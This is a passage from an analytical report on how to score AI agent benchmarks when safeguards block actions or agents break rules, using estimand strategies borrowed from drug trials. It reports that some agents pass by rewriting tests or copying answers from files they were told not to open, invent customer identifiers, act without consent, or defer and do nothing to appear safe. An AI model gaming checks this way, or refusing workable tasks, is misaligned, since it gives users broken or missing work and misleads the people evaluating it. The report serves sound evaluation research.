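The study compared three designs. In the baseline, Tool-Calling, the model's actions take effect immediately. In Triad, the same model plays three roles: a planner picks the next step, an actor writes the tool call or reply, and a verifier approves or rejects it. Triad-Safety also gives the verifier the written policy rules. After a rejection, the actor reads the verifier's criticism and tries again, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejects all three, the last one takes effect anyway.

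Sah and colleagues ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, three times on each of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, for 2,970 runs in total. An audit script searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing records before verifying the customer's identity, completing an irreversible transaction without explicit consent, and using made-up identifiers. Successes without a violation count as safe and the rest as unsafe, and the overall success rate includes both. The table gives the overall rate, with safe successes in brackets.

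| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The verifier barely changed overall success. The largest drop, from 28.7% to 25.3% for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, is within the noise of three repetitions. In the same comparison, safe successes rose from one to seven out of 150 runs. An evaluator who reported only the treatment-policy score would show the drop in overall success without the increase in safe successes.

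Almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's successes were safe under any design, although the verifier caught 94.1% of its non-compliant proposals in retail. Sah and colleagues attribute this to poor recovery, meaning that the agent can't find a permitted alternative after a block. The verifier's instructions may also have contributed, because they told it to approve every identity search, while the audit script counted made-up identifiers as violations. Such identifiers appeared in 93.7% of this model's retail runs. In one baseline run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The verifier would probably have approved that search.

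The study lists 41 to 82 verifier interventions for each set of 150 airline runs, and 154 to 246 for each set of 345 retail runs. These seem to be counts of runs with at least one intervention, because the logs contain more than 2,400 separate rejections. If so, the verifier intervened in 27% to 71% of runs, depending on the model, design and domain. With the written rules, it intervened much less often on GLM-4-9B (41 interventions instead of 81 in airline), but the agent did not succeed more often.

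Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of runs with at least one intervention that end in success. After policy rejections, it was 21% to 26% in airline and 6% to 17% in retail. Their abstract gives a retail figure of "near 0%", but that covers only rejections under the safety rules, of which GPT-OSS-20B had three. The recovery rates are less alarming than they look because these agents usually fail whether or not the verifier blocks them. Under Triad, GLM-4-9B's recovery rates were 26.2% in airline and 6.0% in retail, close to its success rates for all runs of 26.0% and 5.5%.

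The clearest drawback was the extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the baseline, although the planner accounted for some of the increase.

The limit on conversation length also affected the comparison. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks in the baseline and 9.3% under Triad-Safety. After 15 turns, the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%. An evaluator who stopped the runs at five turns would have reported a large drop in task completion that had mostly disappeared by 15. GLM-4-9B was slower, and its baseline success on airline tasks rose from 14.7% at ten turns to 28.7% at 30. The paper gives two different figures for that baseline at 15 turns, 17.3% and 22.0%. Triad-Safety's 20.7% falls between them, so it is unclear which design was ahead at that point.

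In a separate set of retail runs, raising the turn limit from 15 to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, but raising it further, up to 80, made no difference. The study did not sort tasks by how long they take, so these results concern only the turn limit. Rejected attempts didn't use up turns, so a limit on tokens or elapsed time would have restricted the agents with a verifier more.

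### Other safeguards, other effects

Newer studies suggest that a safeguard can raise the treatment-policy score when a violation would have ruined the outcome anyway. *NOMOS* (2026) used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, to test a gate that checks tool calls against a written policy. If an airline agent cancels a booking that isn't eligible, the database ends up wrong and the run fails. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still do something else. With the gate, the ratio of pass^5 to pass^1, a measure of consistency, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Retail results went in the opposite direction, which the researchers attribute to the order of the agents' actions. The shop allows one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer update the address, with or without the gate.

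*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) also found higher success with guardrails on every benchmark it used, but several of the gains could easily be due to chance, including those for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on τ²-bench.

A safeguard can also lower an agent's score by preventing unsafe completions. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) modified the environment of ordinary desktop tasks so that an easy shortcut would cause damage, such as overwriting unrelated files. Without a guardrail, their agent completed all 45 tasks, 62.2% safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the best guardrail, safe completions stayed at 62.2% and unsafe ones fell to 33.3%. Plain task success therefore dropped from 100% to about 96%, although the agent completed just as many tasks safely.

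Other losses are real. *AgentGuard* (2026) added learned guardrails to a coding agent and had reviewers compare its behaviour with and without them. The reviewers found 129 cases in which the guardrails prevented something abnormal. But in 55 runs, the agent also left undone harmless work that it could still have completed. This loss would affect a user too, and a treatment-policy score includes it if the grader checks the unfinished work.

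### Success after a block is not the effect of the block

Sah and colleagues also sorted the 1,980 runs that had a verifier by what went wrong. Runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only rejections, 13.1% for runs with only tool errors, and 7.7% for runs with both. The 2.6-point difference between the first two groups does not establish that a rejection lowers an agent's chance of success by that much.

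The verifier does not choose runs at random. It acts when the agent proposes something questionable, which probably happens more on difficult tasks and in runs that are already going badly. Let *I* be 1 if the verifier intervenes and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) be a run's outcomes with and without the intervention. The observed gap between the two groups is then

E[*Y*(1) | *I* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *I* = 0] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *I* = 1] + (E[*Y*(0) | *I* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *I* = 0]).

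The first term on the right is the effect of the verifier's interventions on the runs where it intervened. The term in brackets is the difference there would have been between the two groups without any interventions. The logs never contain *Y*(0) for a run with an intervention, so they can't be used to separate the two terms.

The second term can be large. Suppose an agent does 50 runs on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones, succeeding in 30% of the easy runs and 10% of the hard ones. A verifier blocks something in 10 of the easy runs and 40 of the hard ones, and the blocks have no effect. The blocked runs succeed 14% of the time and the others 26%, a 12-point gap due entirely to task difficulty.

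Something similar may have happened in the study, because the figures pool both models and both domains. GLM-4-9B rarely completed a retail task, and its retail runs under Triad also had the most interventions. The bias can also run the other way, because an agent that gives up early leaves the verifier little to block.

The comparison between designs doesn't have this problem, because each design attempted the same tasks. In that comparison, adding a planner and verifier made little difference to overall success. To measure the effect of a single block, evaluators need to randomise when the verifier intervenes.

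### Who earns the credit when a person takes over

The treatment-policy strategy counts a run as a success if the task ends well, even if a person took over halfway through. Driverless cars provide a long public record of such takeovers. Since 2014, California has required companies testing these cars to report "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

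Suppose a test car fails to slow for a stop sign, the driver brakes, and the car reaches its destination. The trip is evidence that the car and driver can make the journey together, which is useful to know while the driver stays in the seat. But the company intends to remove the driver, and the trip doesn't show that the car could have made the journey alone.

Counting the takeovers separately helps, but the count depends on the driver as well as the car. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group citing the state's data, reports that Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Worse cars, harder routes or more cautious drivers could each have caused the drop. The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

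California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new reporting rules that the state approved in April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide meaningful insight into safety. Under the new rules, a test driver's takeover is reportable only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. Stakeholders had asked for this measure, partly to avoid reporting every routine takeover.

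When a person takes over from an agent, evaluators should record why and what the person did. A supervisor may take over because the agent is about to erase a disk, or because typing the last line is quicker than waiting for the agent to do it. Both runs can succeed, but the credit belongs to the agent and the supervisor together, so the score applies only where someone with similar skill and attention will be watching.

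### The case for the treatment-policy strategy

Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies*, argue that the main analysis of a drug trial should nearly always use this strategy for events such as stopping a drug or taking rescue medication. Three of them work at the FDA. They accept other strategies in supporting analyses, but think too many trials now use those strategies for the main result.

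Fleming and colleagues' first argument extends ICH's concern that leaving out measurements undoes part of what randomisation achieved. The drug can affect who has the event, so the patients who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike. They imagine a trial in which 75% of patients are vigorous and 25% are frail, and doctors can't easily tell them apart at the start. The drug's only effect is to harm the frail patients, who soon stop taking it. An analysis limited to patients still on treatment would compare mostly vigorous patients on the drug with a mixed group on the control, and would miss the harm.

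In a large diabetes trial they cite, patients who stopped their assigned treatment had roughly five to ten times the rate of major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days as those who continued. Stopping was closely tied to the outcome, so analysts could not safely treat it as a random interruption.

The second argument is that a result should be useful to a doctor writing a prescription, who doesn't know whether the patient will later stop the drug or need rescue treatment. A result for "patients who never needed rescue" describes a group that nobody can identify in advance, which Fleming and colleagues call an improper subgroup. They object to hypothetical estimates for the related reason that these depend on untestable assumptions about a world without rescue treatment, which few patients will ever live in.

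They do make exceptions. They would include death in the outcome, as the composite strategy does, but would not normally count stopping a drug as a failure, because the patient may have benefited from it and may continue to. They would also allow analysts to exclude data when the reason is clearly unrelated to the treatment, as with follow-up at Ukrainian sites after February 2022. A cloud outage that affects every agent equally is a similar case.

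### How well the case applies to agents

Much of this applies to AI agents. Hard tasks are like the frail patients, because if a safeguard mostly stops an agent on hard tasks, the remaining runs will overstate the agent's ability. A company choosing an agent is also like the doctor, because it cannot know in advance which tasks will set off its filter.

The objection to hypothetical estimates is weaker for agents, because an evaluator can often run the task again with the safeguard off.

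Cheating is a more serious problem. Fleming and colleagues require an endpoint that measures how patients feel, function or survive, or a reliable substitute. An asthma patient who took a rescue drug does breathe more easily, so the measurement is accurate. But when an agent passes by rewriting the tests, its program may still be broken, and counting that run as a success misstates even what the agent and safeguard achieved together. If all 25 of B's rule-breaking successes were like this, a user would get 40 working results from B, not 65.

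Other violations leave a real result. For example, an agent might change the correct booking without checking the customer's identity. The treatment-policy score is accurate about the outcome, but it gives full credit for work that an airline could not accept. Hidden tests won't catch the violation, because nothing is wrong with the final state.

FDA recommends reporting a treatment-policy result together with how often each event occurred. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, similarly advises reporting safety violations as well as success. Listing those counts beside the scores for A and B lets readers see that B's lead may depend on its violations.

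A strict safeguard can also hide what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports on independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for sensitive topics such as biology and cybersecurity. Depending on the settings, a flagged prompt either went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, or got no answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the tester Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and at 55.56% (94th place) when each refusal counted as a failure.

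Both are reasonable treatment-policy scores, one for users who have the fallback and one for users who don't. But neither shows how Fable 5 would have done on the flagged questions, which a researcher studying dangerous capabilities would want to know.

Fallbacks can also make different agents look alike. The FDA raises this concern about trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because patients in both groups may take the same additional medication. If two agents hand the same 40% of tasks to the same backup model, a 20-point gap between them on the other tasks shrinks to 12 points overall. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agents are nearly equal.

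Finally, the score applies only to the safeguard settings used in the test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. After that, a score that included the old fallbacks no longer described what users received. Strictness also varies between models. Anthropic expected the safeguards of Fable 5.1 to trigger less often than those of Fable 5 at launch, but more often than those of Opus 5. A difference in treatment-policy scores between two models may come partly from their classifiers, so evaluators need to record the safeguard's version and settings as carefully as the model's.

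## Counting interventions and violations as failures

Agent B's 25 rule-breaking successes are worth little to a company that cannot accept work done against its rules. That company needs to know how often the agent finishes a task without breaking a rule. Under the composite strategy, an evaluator therefore scores every run with a violation as a failure, even if the final state is correct.

For *n* runs, the score is

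(1/*n*) Σ *C*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ),

where *C*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* completed the task and *V*ᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule along the way. A run earns credit only if it meets both conditions. Agent A scores 50% and agent B 40%. B led by seven points when the evaluator accepted every verdict, and on the same 200 runs it now trails by ten.

The strategy gives every run a value, including runs that a safeguard stopped halfway, so the evaluator never has to estimate an unobserved outcome. But the evaluator has to choose which events count as failures. The formula above counts only violations. Other evaluators might add blocked commands, human takeovers or refusals, and each addition can lower the score but never raise it. A composite score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator lists the events counted as failures.

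### Completion under policy

Agent research usually calls this score completion under policy, a name that comes from *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in three business web applications: GitLab, where programmers manage code; SuiteCRM, which holds customer records; and the administration pages of an online shop. The policies require an agent to ask before irreversible actions, stay within the areas it may access, avoid inventing data, put the organisation's rules above the user's wishes, resist hidden instructions and report errors openly. The harness repeats the active policies at every step, so an agent that breaks one has been told about it.

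Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available agents, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Share of completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without violating a policy. Both figures are generous, because a task counts if any of three attempts succeeds. When all three attempts had to succeed and comply, the best agent completed 5%.

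*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4-mini on the GitLab and SuiteCRM tasks. The agent completed 17.5% of them, and 14.2% under policy (without a violation). On GitLab the two rates were the same (17.4%), but on SuiteCRM the rate fell from 20.5% to 5.1% under policy. With a library of learned skills, each stored with the conditions under which it is safe to use, the agent completed 38.9% of all tasks, and 31.3% under policy. The gap between the two overall rates more than doubled in percentage points, but about a fifth of the completed tasks involved a violation with or without the library.

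The score also depends on how many rules a task carries. Levy and colleagues found that completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although plain completion hardly changed. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a single violation loses the credit. The GitLab tasks have about eight policies each on average, and the hardest SuiteCRM tasks about 19. If an agent broke each rule independently 5% of the time, 66% of its completions would still count under eight rules and 38% under 19. So an agent may do worse under policy on one benchmark than on another because the first has more rules per task.

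### How much the stricter score changes

Other benchmarks use the same score under different names. *SafePred* (2026) calls it "Success under Policy", and *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "safety-gated success rate". How far this score falls below plain success varies widely.

*AgentS4D* (2026), at one extreme, tested 20 combinations of harness and model on workspace tasks with built-in risks. The agents completed the task in 93.7% of runs, but 70.7% of those completions were unsafe, so only 27.5% of all runs were completed safely. The combination with the highest completion rate, 98.5%, completed the task safely in about 10% of runs.

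*AeroCopilotBench* is at the other extreme. It simulates emergencies in two light aircraft. The model reads instruments and sets switches while someone else flies. Yuan and colleagues took the 73 tasks and their 259 safety constraints from the aircraft's operating handbooks. One constraint forbids restoring electrical power before a fire is out. A violation still counts if the model later corrects the mistake. The models did not get the handbooks' emergency procedures and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

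Twelve models attempted each task three times, for 2,628 runs in total. Their safety-gated success rates ranged from 12.3% to 72.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest. The safety condition barely changed the overall success rate, which was 39.0% with it and would have been 39.7% without it. Only 20 of the 1,604 failed runs had completed the task but lost credit for a violation.

This was because most runs with violations also failed, not because violations were rare. The agents broke a constraint in 296 runs, and in 276 of those they also failed to complete the procedure. In an emergency checklist, an unsafe action probably tends to spoil the result, whereas an office agent can leak a file and still deliver a perfect report. Evaluators therefore can't estimate a composite score by applying a standard reduction to the plain success rate, and have to check their own runs for violations.

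### Different failures with the same score

An agent can score zero because it could not do the task, because it did the task by forbidden means, or because it broke a rule and failed anyway. The composite score is the same in all three cases.

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max have nearly the same safety-gated success rate, 59.4% and 58.9%, but Gemini violated a constraint in only 0.5% of its runs, compared with 9.6% for Qwen. The success rate does not show this difference, which matters a great deal in a cockpit. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs that were safe but incomplete, which was 40.2% for Gemini and 31.5% for Qwen. Subtracting this share and the success rate from 100% gives the share of unsafe runs.

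Giving rule violations the same zero as ordinary failures is most misleading when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities. For example, an agent that crashes the CVE-Bench server without using the intended vulnerability now fails the task, even though it has shown that it can take down a server. METR's usual practice of marking cheating as failure carries a similar risk. Someone who wanted to misuse an agent would not care whether it followed the task's rules, so a low composite score is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

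Evaluators who want to assess dangerous abilities need a separate count of the runs that succeeded but involved a violation. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) reports all four combinations of success or failure with safe or unsafe behaviour. When GPT-5 planned actions for simulated robots, 41.0% of its runs were successful but unsafe. A composite score would have grouped those runs with the ones in which GPT-5 could not produce a working plan.

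Giving violations the same zero as ordinary failures can also encourage cheating. An agent that cannot complete a task legitimately scores zero whether it gives up or an evaluator catches it cheating, but it gets full credit if the cheating goes unnoticed. A developer who trains or selects models on this score may end up favouring models that cheat in this situation.

### Minor violations, serious violations and penalty weights

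Completion under policy penalizes all violations equally. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, an agent loses credit for a task if it permanently deletes data without being told to. It loses the same credit if it submits a form without asking for confirmation, even though the simulated user approves every request and asking would have changed nothing.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tried to measure severity. They used two existing simulator benchmarks to study vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Without changing the tasks, they checked each run for eight kinds of violation, such as pressing too hard on furniture, knocking other objects aside or tilting a full cup.

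On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, 15 models had success rates above 90%, but each was unsafe in 18% to 28% of its runs. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each model's successes involved a violation.

Fan and colleagues also report the success-but-unsafe rate, the share of all runs that succeeded but included a violation. Subtracting it from the success rate gives the composite score. By itself, the rate can make a weak model look good. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest success-but-unsafe rate on LIBERO, 10.8%, partly because many of its unsafe runs failed. It ranked third worst of the 18 models by severity.

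The severity measure works as follows. Each constraint has a limit τ and a higher level *s* that the researchers regard as clearly severe. If the measured value *x* exceeds the limit, the violation scores

min(1, (*x* − τ) / (*s* − τ)).

For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons therefore scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although both would score the same under a yes-or-no rule. Each run gets the score of its worst violation, and the Violation Severity Index is the average over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero.

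This is a clear improvement for a single kind of violation. It is less convincing for comparing different kinds, because someone has to decide what counts as severe for each. Fan and colleagues set each severe level at twice the limit. For contact force, they took the factor of two from a standard on robots touching people, although the simulated scenes contain no people. On this scale, pushing a neighbouring object 10 millimetres scores 1, the same as a 400-newton contact. They acknowledge that equal scores do not mean equal harm.

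Combining success and violations into a single score requires a similar judgement. Suppose a success with a violation loses a share *w* of its credit. When *w* is 0, every success gets full credit, and when *w* is 1, the score equals completion under policy. Agent A scores 50 + 8(1 − *w*) and agent B scores 40 + 25(1 − *w*).

| Credit lost for a violation (*w*) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
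| 0 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.3 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

The agents tie at *w* = 7/17, or about 0.41. An evaluator who sets *w* to 0.3 will report that B is better, and one who sets it to 0.5 will report that A is. The logs can't be used to choose between these weights, because the right weight depends on how bad a violation is compared with an unfinished task, and that differs between an airline and a hobbyist. The weight can be greater than 1 if changing the wrong person's booking is worse than leaving a booking unchanged.

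Weighting violations is legitimate, but any choice of weights is a value judgement, including giving every violation a weight of 1. Readers who see only the final score cannot tell that it depends on such a judgement. If the evaluator publishes the counts of clean successes and of each kind of violation, readers can apply their own weights.

### Charging the agent for a safeguard's mistakes

Interventions are easier to count than violations because the harness logs every block automatically. But counting each intervention as a failure penalizes the agent for the safeguard's false alarms. If the safeguard blocked one command in each of ten of A's clean successes, A's score would fall from 50% to 40%, the same as B's, even if all ten blocks were mistakes.

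The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *SafePred* defines a safeguard's false-positive rate as the proportion of safe actions that it classes as unsafe. If the rate is 1% and errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 safe actions in a run has a 39% chance of having at least one blocked. An agent that would otherwise complete half its tasks without a violation would then score about 30%. With ten actions, the chance of a block is just under 10%, so an evaluator might conclude that the agent is worse at long tasks when it only had more opportunities to trigger the safeguard.

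Evaluators can avoid this by reviewing the blocked actions and counting only the real violations, which follows ICH's advice to split events by their reason.

If a safeguard correctly blocks a forbidden action and the agent then finishes the task properly, the right score depends on what the evaluator is testing. An evaluator testing the agent and safeguard together can count the run as a clean success, because nothing forbidden took effect. An evaluator testing the agent alone should count the attempt as a violation, because the action would have gone through without the safeguard.

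### Agents that stay safe by doing nothing

Some evaluators report safety separately, as the share of runs without a violation. An agent can get a perfect compliance rate by doing nothing. In *HarmonyGuard*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and completion under policy for a web agent without added defences, using three groups of *ST-WebAgentBench* policies. Compliance ranged from 88% to 96%, but completion under policy was 3% to 7%, so the great majority of compliant runs had not completed the task.

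Completion under policy corrects this because an idle run doesn't complete the task and so gets no credit. But some completion checks can't detect idle runs, and the correction doesn't work with those checks.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns empty responses on τ-bench. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that cannot be changed, and the agent should refuse and leave the database alone. On such a task, the grader records a success if the database is unchanged, whether the agent checked the ticket rules or did nothing.

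Adding a compliance condition does not help, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Its completion under policy would also be 38%, which is higher than every airline result in Sah and colleagues' study of verifiers on the same benchmark. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 τ-bench airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven models scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%. GPT-5 is more useful than an empty reply, so its score is hard to interpret without the do-nothing figure.

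Zhu and colleagues turned this and similar findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It advises designers to make the correct final state complex enough that trivial changes won't produce it, and to publish the scores of trivial agents. *AeroCopilotBench* followed a stricter rule, accepting a task only if a program that submits immediately without touching the controls scored zero on it.

This rule would exclude tasks where refusing is the right answer, and a customer-service benchmark needs some of those. For these tasks, the grader could require the agent to look up the customer's ticket and tell them why it can't be changed.

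### Agents that never reach the risky part

An agent can also seem safe because it fails early. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, WebVoyager lost the smallest share of its completions to policy violations, but Levy and colleagues think this is because it seldom reached the pages where the policies applied, not because it behaved more safely.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts the situations in which a safety rule applies to a robot. For example, one rule requires a robot to hold a grasped object steadily until release. Each grasp is a "triggered event", which the robot handles either safely or unsafely. Dividing violations by triggered events gives a risk per opportunity, so a robot does not look safer just because it attempted less.

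They also calculate coverage, the number of safety rules triggered in a run divided by the number triggered in a proper demonstration of the task. If a demonstration triggers eight rules and the robot triggers two before it gets stuck, coverage is 25%, and following those two rules is weak evidence of safety.

An experiment with safety instructions shows why a report should give both completion and violation rates. With its ordinary instructions, one robot model succeeded in 43.9% of runs and had a violation rate of 71.8%. When a short prompt told it to put safety above success, these figures fell to 26.4% and 69.4%. A longer prompt that listed specific precautions reduced them to 6.9% and 65.1%. Huang and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory, and it involved only one kind of model. Still, the violation rate alone would have made the long prompt look like an improvement, even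 though the robot had almost stopped completing tasks.

Failure is not always a sign of caution, however. In Huang and colleagues' main results, failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones. Failing robots tended to retry, grasp objects again and bump into things.

### Stopping to ask

Deferral, where the agent stops and asks the user for a decision, is different from both doing nothing and failing. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives it a separate category. The benchmark's 110 tasks are ordinary office requests in which the agent could cause harm. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about putting an employee on a formal improvement plan. The agent can book the meeting, but it should not put the reason on a calendar the whole company can read.

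Each run ends in one of three ways: the agent completes the task safely, defers without having acted unsafely, or takes an unsafe action. Li and colleagues' main score is the share of tasks on which all five attempts avoid unsafe actions, with deferrals counted as passes.

| Model | Tasks with all five attempts safe |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
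| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.1% |

The researchers selected tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so these rates do not describe office work in general. The safety labels are also imperfect, because the model that judged the runs agreed with the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time.

Counting deferral as a pass makes sense if the aim is to measure avoided harm, and Li and colleagues state that their score does not measure completion. But an agent that began every task with a question and then stopped would score 100%. Asking the user may be the best response on the 19 tasks where the request itself conflicts with a safety boundary. On the other 91, an agent that defers may leave undone work it could have finished safely. Completion under policy has the opposite problem, because asking a sensible question scores the same zero as leaking a secret. Partial credit for deferral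 would be a compromise, but the evaluator would again have to choose a weight.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by pairing each unsafe task with a matching safe one, for 300 pairs in total. If the agent stops or escalates on the safe task instead of completing it, the benchmark records a false abstention. An agent that always stops will never do anything unsafe, but it will have a false abstention on every safe task.

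## Estimating what would have happened without the event

The hypothetical strategy targets the outcome each run would have had if the event had not happened. Evaluators who count every stopped run as a failure don't need to estimate this outcome, but some questions depend on it. For example, a security agency wants to know what a model could do for an attacker who got past its filters, and a company with a looser filter than the test laboratory's wants to know how the agent would perform with its own filter.

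### Two outcomes for every run

Statisticians define this target with potential outcomes, meaning the results that the same run would have under different conditions, only one of which ever occurs. Let *Y*(*a*, *m*) be the outcome when agent *a* attempts a task, with *m* = 1 if the event happens and *m* = 0 if somebody prevents it. An agent's hypothetical score is E[*Y*(*a*, 0)], and the difference between agents A and B is

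E[*Y*(A, 0)] − E[*Y*(B, 0)].

*Single-World Intervention Graphs for Defining, Identifying, and Communicating Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives a formula of the same form for the two arms of a drug trial.

The evaluator observes the verdict *Y*(*a*, 0) only in runs without the event, and sees at most *Y*(*a*, 1) in the others. *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2021) notes that trial statisticians have mostly treated such unobserved outcomes as missing data. The investigators in the dupilumab trial took this approach.

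### What "without the event" can mean

Under ICH's definition, which Fang and Jin quote, the analyst has to define the scenario in which the event would not occur. In Fang and Jin's example, rescue medication is unavailable, so a patient who gets worse goes without it. In a scenario where the patient never needs rescue medication, the patient also goes without it but is much healthier.

"Without the event" is also ambiguous for stopped runs. Suppose an agent is repairing a payroll database and a filter ends the run when the agent tries to delete a table. If the filter had been off, the deletion would have gone through, and it might have allowed a quick repair or destroyed the records. If the filter had been on but had not been triggered, the agent would have had to choose a different command. Its success would then have depended on whether there was a permitted way to make the repair and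 whether the agent found it.

"Without the violation" is also unclear, because it could mean a better test that prevents the violation or a better-behaved agent that chooses not to commit it. Suppose an agent passes a programming task by copying the expected answers from a file it was told not to open. If the evaluator removes the file, the agent might do the work properly, but it might also waste its budget looking for the file or find another shortcut. If the file is still there and the agent chooses not to use it, all its effort goes into the program.

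These are four different estimands. An evaluator can switch off a filter or remove a file, but cannot directly make an agent behave differently. The obvious approach is to instruct the agent, but for one model, none of the wordings METR tested brought the cheating rate below 70%.

Qu and Lipkovich (2020), in *Implementation of ICH E9 (R1)*, distinguish three hypothetical scenarios for a patient who stops taking a drug:

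- the patient would have continued as planned;
- the patient would have had no treatment from the start;
- the patient would have taken the drug until the event and nothing afterwards.

They recommend imagining that the patient continued if the reason for stopping was unrelated to the drug, such as a clinic closing during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the patient stopped because of side effects, they think one of the other two may be appropriate, because the patient would get little or no benefit from a drug they can't tolerate.

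A false alarm resembles the closed clinic, so it seems fair to estimate how the run would have ended if it had continued. If the safeguard stopped the agent for copying out private data, the stop is more like a side effect. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent's users would get could grade the work as it stood when the run ended.

### Scores and bounds for agents A and B

Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often A and B would have succeeded cleanly if no run had been stopped and no rule had been broken. A has 20 runs with a stop or a violation (8 + 2 + 10), and B has 50 (25 + 5 + 20). Let *q* be the probability that one of these runs would have ended in a clean success. If *q* is the same for both agents, A scores 50 + 20*q* and B scores 40 + 50*q*.

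| *q* | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.2 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| 1/3 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 90.0 |

A leads if *q* is below one third, and B leads if it is above. Looking for the value at which a conclusion changes is called a tipping-point analysis. The first and last rows give the bounds on each score, which are 50 to 70 for A and 40 to 90 for B, whatever would have happened in the affected runs. These bounds allow for unknown outcomes but not for chance variation in 100 runs.

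The lower bounds equal the composite scores, so reporting only a composite score gives the same number as assuming that none of these runs could have succeeded. Vals AI's score of 55.56% for Claude Fable 5 counted every refusal as a failure, so it can also serve as a lower bound on how the model would have scored if the classifiers had flagged nothing.

The two agents may have different values of *q*. If A's is *q*_A and B's is *q*_B, A leads when *q*_B is less than 0.2 + 0.4*q*_A. If none of A's affected runs would have succeeded, B leads only if more than 20% of its own would have. If all of A's would have succeeded, that threshold rises to 60%.

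One option is to assume that each agent's affected runs would have succeeded at the same rate as its completed runs without violations, which is 62.5% for A and 80% for B. Each agent's score then equals that rate, the same as if the affected runs had been discarded. This method assumes that the affected runs were no harder than the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat when they are stuck.

The result also depends on which events the evaluator imagines away.

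| Scenario | Agent A | Agent B | Which agent leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stops and no violations | 50 + 20*q* | 40 + 50*q* | A if *q* is below 1/3 |
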